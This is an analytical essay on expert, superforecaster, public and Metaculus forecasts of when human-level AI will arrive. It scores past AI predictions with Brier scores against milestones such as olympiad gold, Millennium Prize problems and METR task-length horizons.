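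The institute scores forecasts, so it needs an agreed way to decide whether AGI has arrived. No instrument can measure this, so the institute uses a vote of the panel. This is workable, but it means that the panelists were forecasting their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. The panel could recognize AGI years late if many members want to see it working in every occupation first, or too early if an impressive system persuades most of them before it meets the full definition. The institute has planned for at least three years of surveys, so forecasts of a date like 2065 will never be scored unless the panel continues long after that.

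A footnote in the institute's account describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the definition's 90th percentile. Panelists who had the footnote's version in mind would have given later dates.

The three-year gap between the experts and the superforecasters is small enough to be due to chance. In the 2025 surveys, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts overall, but by spring 2026 the superforecasters' median dates were earlier than the experts', both for AGI and for AI that can reliably complete eight-hour software tasks.

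### Nine months between two answers

The institute had asked one question in its first survey, in the summer of 2025, and repeated it in spring 2026. Panelists judged how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the American statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. Each panelist spread 100% across the levels, which gives an expected level for each person. These are the averages:

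| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

In 2025, the largest group of superforecasters (38%) thought "technology of the decade" was the most likely outcome. In 2026, the largest group (43%) chose "technology of the century". New members can't have caused this change, because the comparison for experts and superforecasters covers only the 264 who answered both times. Among panelists, 15% raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered it by that much.

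The superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts, while the public fell further behind both. You would expect this if the experts had understood something early that careful outsiders then learned. This is some evidence that differences in knowledge, rather than outlook, caused the original gap, because an outlook people had long before they heard of the panel shouldn't change much in nine months.

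Superforecasters may instead have moved towards the experts simply because the institute publishes the results, so they could see that experts rated AI more highly. The institute could test this by withholding the experts' answers from a random half of the superforecasters. The question is also about the size of AI's impact, not the date of human-level AI. A technology could matter as much as electricity and still be unable to do most jobs, so nobody can convert these shifts into changes in the expected date.

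The public's lower expectations don't seem to come from careless answers. The institute compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had done badly, and neither group consistently expected more progress than the other. Both groups may still lack information about AI, which forecasting skill alone wouldn't give them.

### Economists, academics, industry and policy

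The panel's 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists all answered the same questions. People often assume that economists are sceptical about AI and that the industry's employees are enthusiastic about it. If professions attract people with different outlooks, the groups' answers should differ.

The differences between professions were small. The institute compared every pair of professions on each question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%). Chance alone would produce about 5%. The questions covered topics such as AI's share of working hours and electricity use, mostly in 2030 or 2040. They bear only indirectly on timing, and the institute didn't give separate dates for the four professions in its account of the 2026 AGI question.

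Surveys with groups of this size can also miss a moderate gap. If forecasts of when AGI will arrive have a standard deviation of 20 years, the averages of two groups of 70 have to differ by nearly seven years to be statistically significant. A three- or four-year difference between economists and industry employees would probably go undetected.

The result also doesn't cover the people most committed to building AGI. Only 20 of the 76 industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the panel has no category for AGI researchers. The heads of the leading laboratories had publicly predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, far earlier than the typical panelist did. They see unreleased models, but they also use such predictions to raise money, and few groups are as strongly selected.

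Since profession explains so little, most of the disagreement is between individuals in the same line of work. The institute separated that disagreement from each person's own uncertainty. If expert $i$'s forecast has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the variance of all the forecasts pooled together is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{E}(\sigma_i^2)+\operatorname{Var}(\mu_i)$$

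The first term is the average uncertainty within each expert's forecast, and the second is the disagreement between experts. In the first three surveys the two were almost equal, at 49% and 51% of the total. So even if every expert adopted the same central forecast, the standard deviation would fall by only about 30%. The rest is the experts' own uncertainty, which choosing respondents more carefully can't remove.

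### The three scenarios

The institute initially misreported what the panel's best-known early result meant. In the first survey, panelists read descriptions of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the first version of its report, released in November 2025, the institute said that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

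A forum post from the same month, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, pointed out that the panelists were asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that figure. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

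A little algebra shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Let $p$ be a panelist's probability that the rapid scenario really will be the best match. Let $h$ be the share of the panel that would choose it if it were, and $m$ the share that would choose it even if it weren't. The vote share to expect is

$$v=p\,h+(1-p)\,m$$

This equals $p$ if the panel always judges correctly ($h$ is 100% and $m$ is zero). If $h$ is 70% and $m$ is 18%, an expected vote of 23% corresponds to a probability of only about 10%. If $m$ is 5% instead, the probability is about 28%. The published figure could therefore have been too high or too low, and further analysis of the answers could not show which.

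The institute accepted the point and changed the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The critic largely credited another forum user, titotal, who had also written to the institute. The 2026 AGI question doesn't have this problem because respondents directly estimated the probability that a majority would agree.

The critic's other objection was that the slow scenario was already very ambitious. In that scenario, by 2030 AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can produce a song as good as a major label's. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panelists who expected AI to stagnate had no option that matched their view, and the three descriptions may have led everyone else to treat a lot of progress as the minimum.

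A co-author of the report replied that the wording "best matching" let people choose the slow scenario even if they expected slower progress than it described, and that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. Some people had even complained that the slow scenario had already come true. Another reader thought this made matters worse, because the question mixed disagreement about AI in 2025 with disagreement about the future. The reader suggested describing slow progress as no significant improvement since 2025.

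The objection is plausible but untested. To test whether the scenarios influenced people, researchers would need to give a random half of the panel a second version of the question with a lower minimum. The author said the institute was already running experiments on framing.

The critic's most dramatic example of a framing effect came from an earlier survey by the institute. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The author replied that this was mostly a problem of measuring very small probabilities. That seems fair, so the example is a poor guide to questions about AGI dates, where most answers are nowhere near one in a million. The critic also mentioned the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations in the AI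 Impacts survey, which is much more relevant.

### Anthropic's staff and US adults

The forecasts of the panel's experts and members of the public differ moderately. In 2025, for example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. The gap is far wider in the survey by Sacher and colleagues. There, 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults, though the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

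Respondents said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert, regardless of whether anyone would actually use it. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The discovery task involves one very difficult ability, so a person who expects AI to manage it by 2030 needn't expect human-level AI by then.

Anthropic's staff and the public agree about how good AI is now, but the staff may know more about how fast it has been improving. They have closely watched one model replace another, whereas many members of the public may have tried only a recent one. This knowledge, rather than greater optimism, could be why the staff expect more from AI. Asking people what AI could do two years ago would test this. If members of the public who remember accurately expect nearly as much as the staff do, knowledge explains much of the gap. If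 they still expect far less, outlook becomes the better explanation.

The survey also asked people about their own jobs. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of the work they do now, but only 5% of US workers thought the same about theirs. This comparison is harder to interpret because the jobs differ. A nurse and a programmer could hold the same views about AI and still give very different answers. Comparing Anthropic's programmers with programmers elsewhere would remove most of the difference in jobs.

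In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues concluded that the groups don't seem to have different theories of the labour market. That narrows the disagreement to what AI will be able to do and how much time it will save. But the pattern doesn't show whether the people who expect more from AI are optimistic or well informed, since it would look the same either way.

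The researchers left out "don't know" answers, but this doesn't explain the gap on Nobel-level discoveries. At most about a fifth of adults answered "don't know" to any question. Even if a fifth had done so on this one, and all of them actually expected such a discovery by 2030, the share of adults expecting one would rise from 39% to only 51%.

The adults' answer wasn't very stable, however. According to PyTorchKR, the polling company Morning Consult put the questions to another 7,613 adults in late September, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen five points in about five weeks, to 44%. Random error alone shouldn't produce a change that large in samples of this size. Either the news had changed people's minds or the online panel had supplied a somewhat different mix of people. Anthropic polled the staff only once, over four days in August, so there is no equivalent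 figure for them.

### An open crowd with a scoreboard

According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026*, anyone can join Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts, scores them and tracks each person's performance. The users are self-selected rather than invited, and they also choose which questions to answer.

Writers sometimes list the forecasting site Metaculus among expert forecasts. In the forum exchange *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions*, a reader objected to an article that had done this, and one of the article's authors agreed to make the distinction clearer. The author acknowledged that most Metaculus forecasters aren't experts in the subject, but defended including the site, saying it has a better record than many AI experts and superforecasters.

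In mid-2026 the site's median date for the first "general AI" was 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the combined forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,900 people had answered. For "weakly general" AI, an easier target, the median was 3 September 2027.

According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, a general AI in this sense has to pass a Turing test, show robotic skills, and score highly on two benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and APPS (programming problems). One system has to pass all four tests, so the date depends on whichever takes longest. If the tests were independent and equally hard, a 50% chance of passing all four by a given year would require an 84% chance of passing each.

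Longterm Wiki also warns that a system could pass all four and still not be able to work independently enough to replace human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is much broader, though it involves no robotics. Much of the 20-year gap between the two medians could therefore come from the different definitions. The institute could test this by asking its own panel Metaculus's question.

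The site's users have also changed their minds more than once. When GPT-4o and o3 were among the newest models, their median forecast for general AI was mid-2030. A copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved on 26 February 2026 shows April 2033. By the autumn at the latest, the median had fallen to November 2030. The number of forecasters had grown only from about 1,800 to 1,900 since February, so newcomers are unlikely to explain a shift of two and a half years unless existing users had stopped updating their forecasts.

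Scoring gives Metaculus users feedback that AI forecasters usually lack, but only on settled questions. Someone with an excellent record on elections and wars may have no record on AGI. Scoring also doesn't ensure that the crowd's answers are consistent with each other. Users expect superintelligence to follow weakly general AI after a median of 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that would be January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians don't strictly add up, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, so the 1,900 who gave a date for general AI may not share that view.

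## Forecasts that can already be checked

Nobody can score a forecast of human-level AI yet, but many shorter-range forecasts about AI have come due. Since 2022 most groups have expected too little progress, and superforecasters have missed by more than people who study AI. But in a tournament that also covered climate, nuclear and biological questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

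### How to score a probability

The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far a probability was from what happened. For a yes-or-no question it is

$$B=(p-o)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

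In 2022, for example, a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. A group of domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, so the superforecasters' score is 0.977², or 0.955, and the experts' is 0.914², or 0.835. Both scores are very bad. If AI had fallen short, both would have been nearly perfect (0.0005 and 0.007), with the superforecasters slightly ahead.

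The Brier score doesn't reward exaggeration. If a person believes the probability is $q$ but reports $p$, the score they should expect is

$$\operatorname{E}(B)=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $p$ equals $q$, so the best strategy is to report what you believe. The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and because of it you have to average scores over many questions to tell skill from luck.

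The questions also have to be reasonably independent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 20% chance. If the events are unrelated, all ten will happen about once in ten million tries. But if they all depend on whether one new method works, and the method has a 20% chance of working, all ten will happen together one time in five. The forecaster would then get a poor score of 0.64 on every question even though the 20% estimates were correct, so ten misses with the same cause should count as little more than one.

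### The 2022 tournament

The olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The institute rewarded them both for accuracy and for explanations that made other people more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) put the group sizes at 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, while the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, a discrepancy that hardly matters because the groups were so close in size.

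By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that actually occurred:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
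| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both groups would have done much better by answering 50% every time.

How strongly these results favour the experts depends on how independent the results are. The experts gave Olympiad gold 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the ratios for the other three rows are between 2.2 and 3.5. If the results were independent, the ratios could be multiplied, making the four results together about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts. But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than almost anyone had expected. If they count as one surprise, the fair ratio is closer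 to three, which is only weak evidence for the experts.

Forecasts about climate technology erred in the opposite direction, overestimating progress. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts had expected 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

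The domain experts thus expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both areas, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. This would happen if specialists tend to expect success in their own field, as Tichy found for other technologies, because their forecasts would then look good whenever the field did well. The experts may also have known something about AI that the superforecasters didn't, but the climate results make it harder to attribute their better AI scores to knowledge alone.

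Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant. With only 38 questions, several of them related, the scoring could have missed a modest difference, but it could hardly have missed one as large as the gap between participants and the public. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly at the third percentile.

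However, individual participants didn't beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that both methods benefited because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat extending the trend. Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and combining their forecasts couldn't correct this.

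### Milestones from the AI Impacts surveys

The AI Impacts surveys asked conference authors about dozens of narrower tasks as well as human-level AI. In 2023, Alexander scored 32 of these milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The table shows some of his dates, with more recent results for the two mathematical milestones.

| Milestone | Median forecast, 2016 | Median forecast, 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
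| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
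| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander was impressed by the 2016 forecasts. By his count, AI had reached six milestones earlier than the median forecast and was late for another six, so the respondents were not biased in either direction. But his table seems to contain eight late milestones: three that AI reached six months to a year late and five that it had still not reached. The table also counts speech transcription and turning a video into a 3D model as achieved, while his table for the 2022 survey counts both as unachieved. Without those two, only four milestones had come early. On that stricter count, the 2016 respondents had expected slightly too much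 progress by 2023.

The five overdue milestones were StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry, phone banking and learning Atari games within 20 minutes. Even if AI had achieved all of them right after Alexander's count, the 2016 forecasts would still have been about one to three years too early. The delay may be partly because developers lost interest, since the timing of a milestone depends in part on whether anyone keeps working on it. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft players in 2019, and the company then worked mostly on other problems.

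The 2022 survey did far worse. Nine of the milestones had happened by the time Alexander scored it, all before the median forecast date. Respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening that early. Some had happened before the survey began. For example, an AI beat poker champions in 2019, but the median respondent put that milestone in 2027.

But these nine misses amount to far fewer than nine separate tests, because ChatGPT satisfied five of the milestones by itself when it came out about three months after the survey closed. The respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years. All five misses came from the same mistake, which was to badly underestimate how much a general language model could already do.

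Alexander suspects that people answer with a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. Respondents in both surveys put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away and hard ones about 50 years away. If people had simply repeated the same number of years, every date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. Well-considered dates wouldn't have moved at all if only the calendar had changed. The median date moved three years later, halfway between these two cases. So the 2016 respondents may have been lucky that their usual answer of several years fit the tasks AI was about to master. Respondents were also poor at predicting the order of events. Alexander puts the correlation between the milestones the 2022 respondents expected soonest and those AI reached at only 0.1 to 0.2.

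The largest errors are in mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates in which the best human score that year was 90. The date forecast in 2016 was 26 years too late, and the one forecast in 2022 was about two years too late. An AI proof from autumn 2026 is a clear example of a theorem worthy of a top journal. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), human experts have worked through the argument, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering". Respondents in 2016 expected such a result to take 50 years, but it took about ten; those in 2022 expected it to take 15 years, but it took about four.

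The 2023 survey took place after ChatGPT's release, but respondents still expected AI to take about 22 years to prove publishable theorems. They expected it to take about 27 years to reach a milestone new to the survey, solving a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI did both within three years. For several other milestones, such as building a payment website from scratch or fine-tuning a language model without help, the combined forecast gave at least an even chance of success by 2028. Those dates have not arrived yet, but AI agents' ability to complete long software tasks suggests that the forecasts for these two milestones will also prove too late.

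### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. Between 18 August and 15 September that year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, another. The 277 experts' median forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the report on that survey. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

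It happened within a year. On 8 September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents under their direction had settled the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the agents found a case in which the equations "blow up". OpenAI had the result checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every logical step.

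The Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous of the seven problems, followed in November. It concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) credits the proof to Anthropic's model Claude, which worked on it for months with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code because a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community confirmed the next day that the code proves the hypothesis.

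The panel's three probabilities score 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16, in order of date. All three scores come from one event, so they are again a single test, and events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Mathematicians had solved one of these problems in 25 years, a rate of about 4% a year. If AI matched that rate, the chance of a solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, almost exactly the median expert's estimates. The typical panelist therefore expected AI, for the first five years, to solve these problems about as fast as the whole mathematical profession had.

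Experts who gave low probabilities often mentioned that record. They also argued that such problems need deep new concepts, and doubted that language models could supply them. Those who gave high probabilities often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within a year and a half. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI solved it first, about two months after that period ended. The president of the Clay Institute had said in June 2025 that AI was still very far from saying anything serious about the problems. In this case an insider with a stake in the outcome was much closer than the panel, but one good prediction is weak evidence that company leaders are reliable unless someone also counts their misses.

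Some panelists may yet be right on a technicality. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and several people gave low probabilities for that reason. If a problem counts as solved only once the institute pays out, no AI solution from 2026 can count before 2028. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute also wants mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it. A person could score well on the 2027 question despite badly underestimating AI.

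A related Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), asked who would solve the next problem, not when. At some point after mid-November 2025, 230 forecasters put AI's chance at 38%, which gives a Brier score of 0.38. This figure can't be compared directly with the panel's, because someone could have given AI good odds of being first while expecting no problem to be solved for decades.

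### The length of software tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks a model can complete. It times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, runs an AI agent on the same ones and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. The model's 80% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts 80% success. A three-hour horizon means the model usually succeeds at tasks that take a skilled person three hours, though the model itself is often much faster.

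When the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was first asked about this measure, in a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Within 18 days of the survey's opening, the record had passed the public's median forecast and risen by five-sixths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of December.

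Anthropic had already announced the model in April, so a well-informed panelist could have known that a strong system had yet to be scored. Part of the error was about when METR would publish. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, scoring a model takes at least one to two weeks, sometimes much longer, and the list of results doesn't cover every leading model. The most recent entry is still the one from 8 May, so 3 hours and 6 minutes is the latest figure, but surely not the best that any model can do by now.

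METR may also have trouble measuring better models. On the day it added the Mythos result, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had described its tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that models could already do almost all of them. Forecasters whose predictions were too low may therefore never learn by how much.

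The panel's answers about a longer task fit poorly with its answers for December. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months is a doubling about every seven months, close to the long-run trend that METR reported in 2025. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Yet the median expert expected eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. Experts apparently extended the trend for a few months and then assumed that it would slow sharply, which may happen, although the trend had shown no sign of slowing.

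### Polls from 1972 and 2009

Two older polls can now be partly checked, depending on how one reads their definitions. In 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when a computing system would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. He published the results in *Nature* the following year. Sotala's later tally has only 63 answers, so four people presumably skipped the question or gave an answer he couldn't use.

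Seventeen of the 63 chose 10 or 20 years, and they were wrong on any reading of the question, because no machine came close by 1992. Another 20 chose 50 years, or 2022. If they had in mind a machine that can hold an intelligent conversation and solve a wide range of problems, they got the year right, since ChatGPT appeared that November. They were too early if they meant a machine that can do whatever an adult can, and by that stricter standard the 26 who answered "more than 50 years" were right. Michie's wording doesn't settle which reading is correct, and his options were so widely spaced that someone who expected 40 years would probably have chosen 50.

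At the AGI-09 conference, the median attendee gave AI a 50% chance of passing the Turing test by 2040. In a March 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, participants talked with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then decided which was which. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a particular character, as the human 73% of the time. This counts as a pass, 15 years before the attendees' median date. However, the organisers in 2009 had told attendees who asked about the test to imagine an hour-long conversation, and the 2025 study doesn't show that a machine would still fool people after an hour.

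The same attendees gave AI a 50% chance of passing a third-grade school exam by 2030. This forecast can be checked without close attention to definitions, because in 2023 GPT-4 was already passing exams for adults, including a simulated US bar exam. The attendees' date for their easiest milestone was about seven years too late, even though many people suspected AGI enthusiasts of giving dates that were too early.

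They also expected AI to pass the Turing test five years before it did research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The Riemann proof is arguably research of that level, although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and Alpöge guided the work. If it counts, Nobel-level research came 19 years before the median date of 2045, and perhaps before any machine passed the hour-long test. The participant who thought such research might be easier for a machine than imitating human quirks may have been right.

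### Whether the early-leaning groups did better

These are the clearest cases in which two groups predicted the same sort of thing and one expected faster progress:

| Forecasts | Expected faster progress | Expected slower progress | Closer to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-level AI, before 2000 | Researchers who made public predictions | Respondents in Michie's poll | Michie's respondents |
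| AI benchmarks and olympiad gold, 2022 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| Hydrogen and carbon capture, 2022 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Superforecasters |
| 18 months of AI progress, scored in 2026 | AI experts | Superforecasters | AI experts |

Forecasters who expected earlier dates were more accurate in both comparisons about recent AI and less accurate in the other two. Before 2000, the researchers who volunteered public predictions gave a median date of 1988, which was far too early by any definition of human-level AI. Since 2022, forecasts that leaned towards early dates have mostly been more accurate.

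Even a group with a strong selection bias towards early dates can underestimate some AI developments. Respondents to the open-call survey at the start of 2025 gave unusually early dates for human-level AI, but they predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual revenue.

Skill at forecasting other subjects has helped less with AI than one might hope. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, of which 56 were about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points on average, but by 0.88 on the AI questions. Alexander describes the gain on AI questions as about half as large, but these figures make it 70% as large. He notes that the AI questions may have been harder.

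Specialists also show little advantage in forecasting politics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock analysed about two decades of forecasts by 284 people who commented on or advised about politics and economics for a living. Specialists were no more accurate on their own subject than well-read experts from other fields. Both groups beat undergraduates but lost to simple statistical rules, much as the participants in the 2022 tournament did. The forecasters' style of thinking made more difference. Those who combined many ideas and readily changed their minds did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

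By that finding, superforecasters should do better on AI, since most of them are the flexible kind, but they have done worse since 2022. People who firmly believed that larger models trained on more data would keep improving did well, because that one theory happened to be right. The AI scores worth comparing all come from a single boom, whereas Tetlock's subjects made forecasts about many countries over many years, so no single theory could keep them accurate for long.

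### From near milestones to human-level AI

The 2016 survey's median dates were exactly right for two short-range forecasts, poker and history essays, but 40 years off for publishable theorems. Anyone who had checked the results in 2023 and decided to trust the survey's longer forecasts would have been badly misled about mathematics.

Near milestones also tend to have a clear test, which helps developers as well as forecasters. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so a company can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the successful ones, but much ordinary work can't be checked this way. METR gives similar reasons why an eight-hour time horizon wouldn't mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its test tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, are unusually well specified, and suit someone new to the project. METR expects time horizons to differ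 by several orders of magnitude between kinds of valuable work.

Strict definitions of human-level AI depend on the last tasks that machines master, so a group could predict every mathematical result correctly and still be decades wrong about nursing or plumbing. The overdue milestones from 2016 are a small warning of this, since they include folding laundry, which sounds far easier than proving a theorem. Human-level AI could also arrive sooner than forecast. If AI can do most AI research, it might speed up progress on the remaining tasks in a way that no earlier milestone would have revealed.

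A forecaster's score over a few years may also depend more on the period than on the forecaster's skill. Someone who always predicts half the wait that others do will look accurate while progress runs at twice the speed others expect. If progress then slows to the expected speed, the same habit will make every date too early, even though the person's knowledge and judgement haven't changed. We could distinguish such a habit from real insight only with a record that covers both fast and slow periods. The climate questions provided a slow case for the 2022 experts, though the people who answered them were presumably not the AI specialists.

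The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between short-range accuracy and long-range views in its tournament. The most accurate participants gave roughly the same estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 as the least accurate ones. The test compared views on risk, not on when human-level AI will arrive, and 38 short-range questions may be too few to identify the best forecasters. Still, the result means that selecting people with good scores does not currently produce agreement about the distant future.

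The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, so its outcome depends on one philosopher's judgement. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. On this single question, the superforecasters' Brier score will be 0.98 and the experts' 0.83 if he has affirmed it, and 0.0001 and 0.008 if he hasn't.
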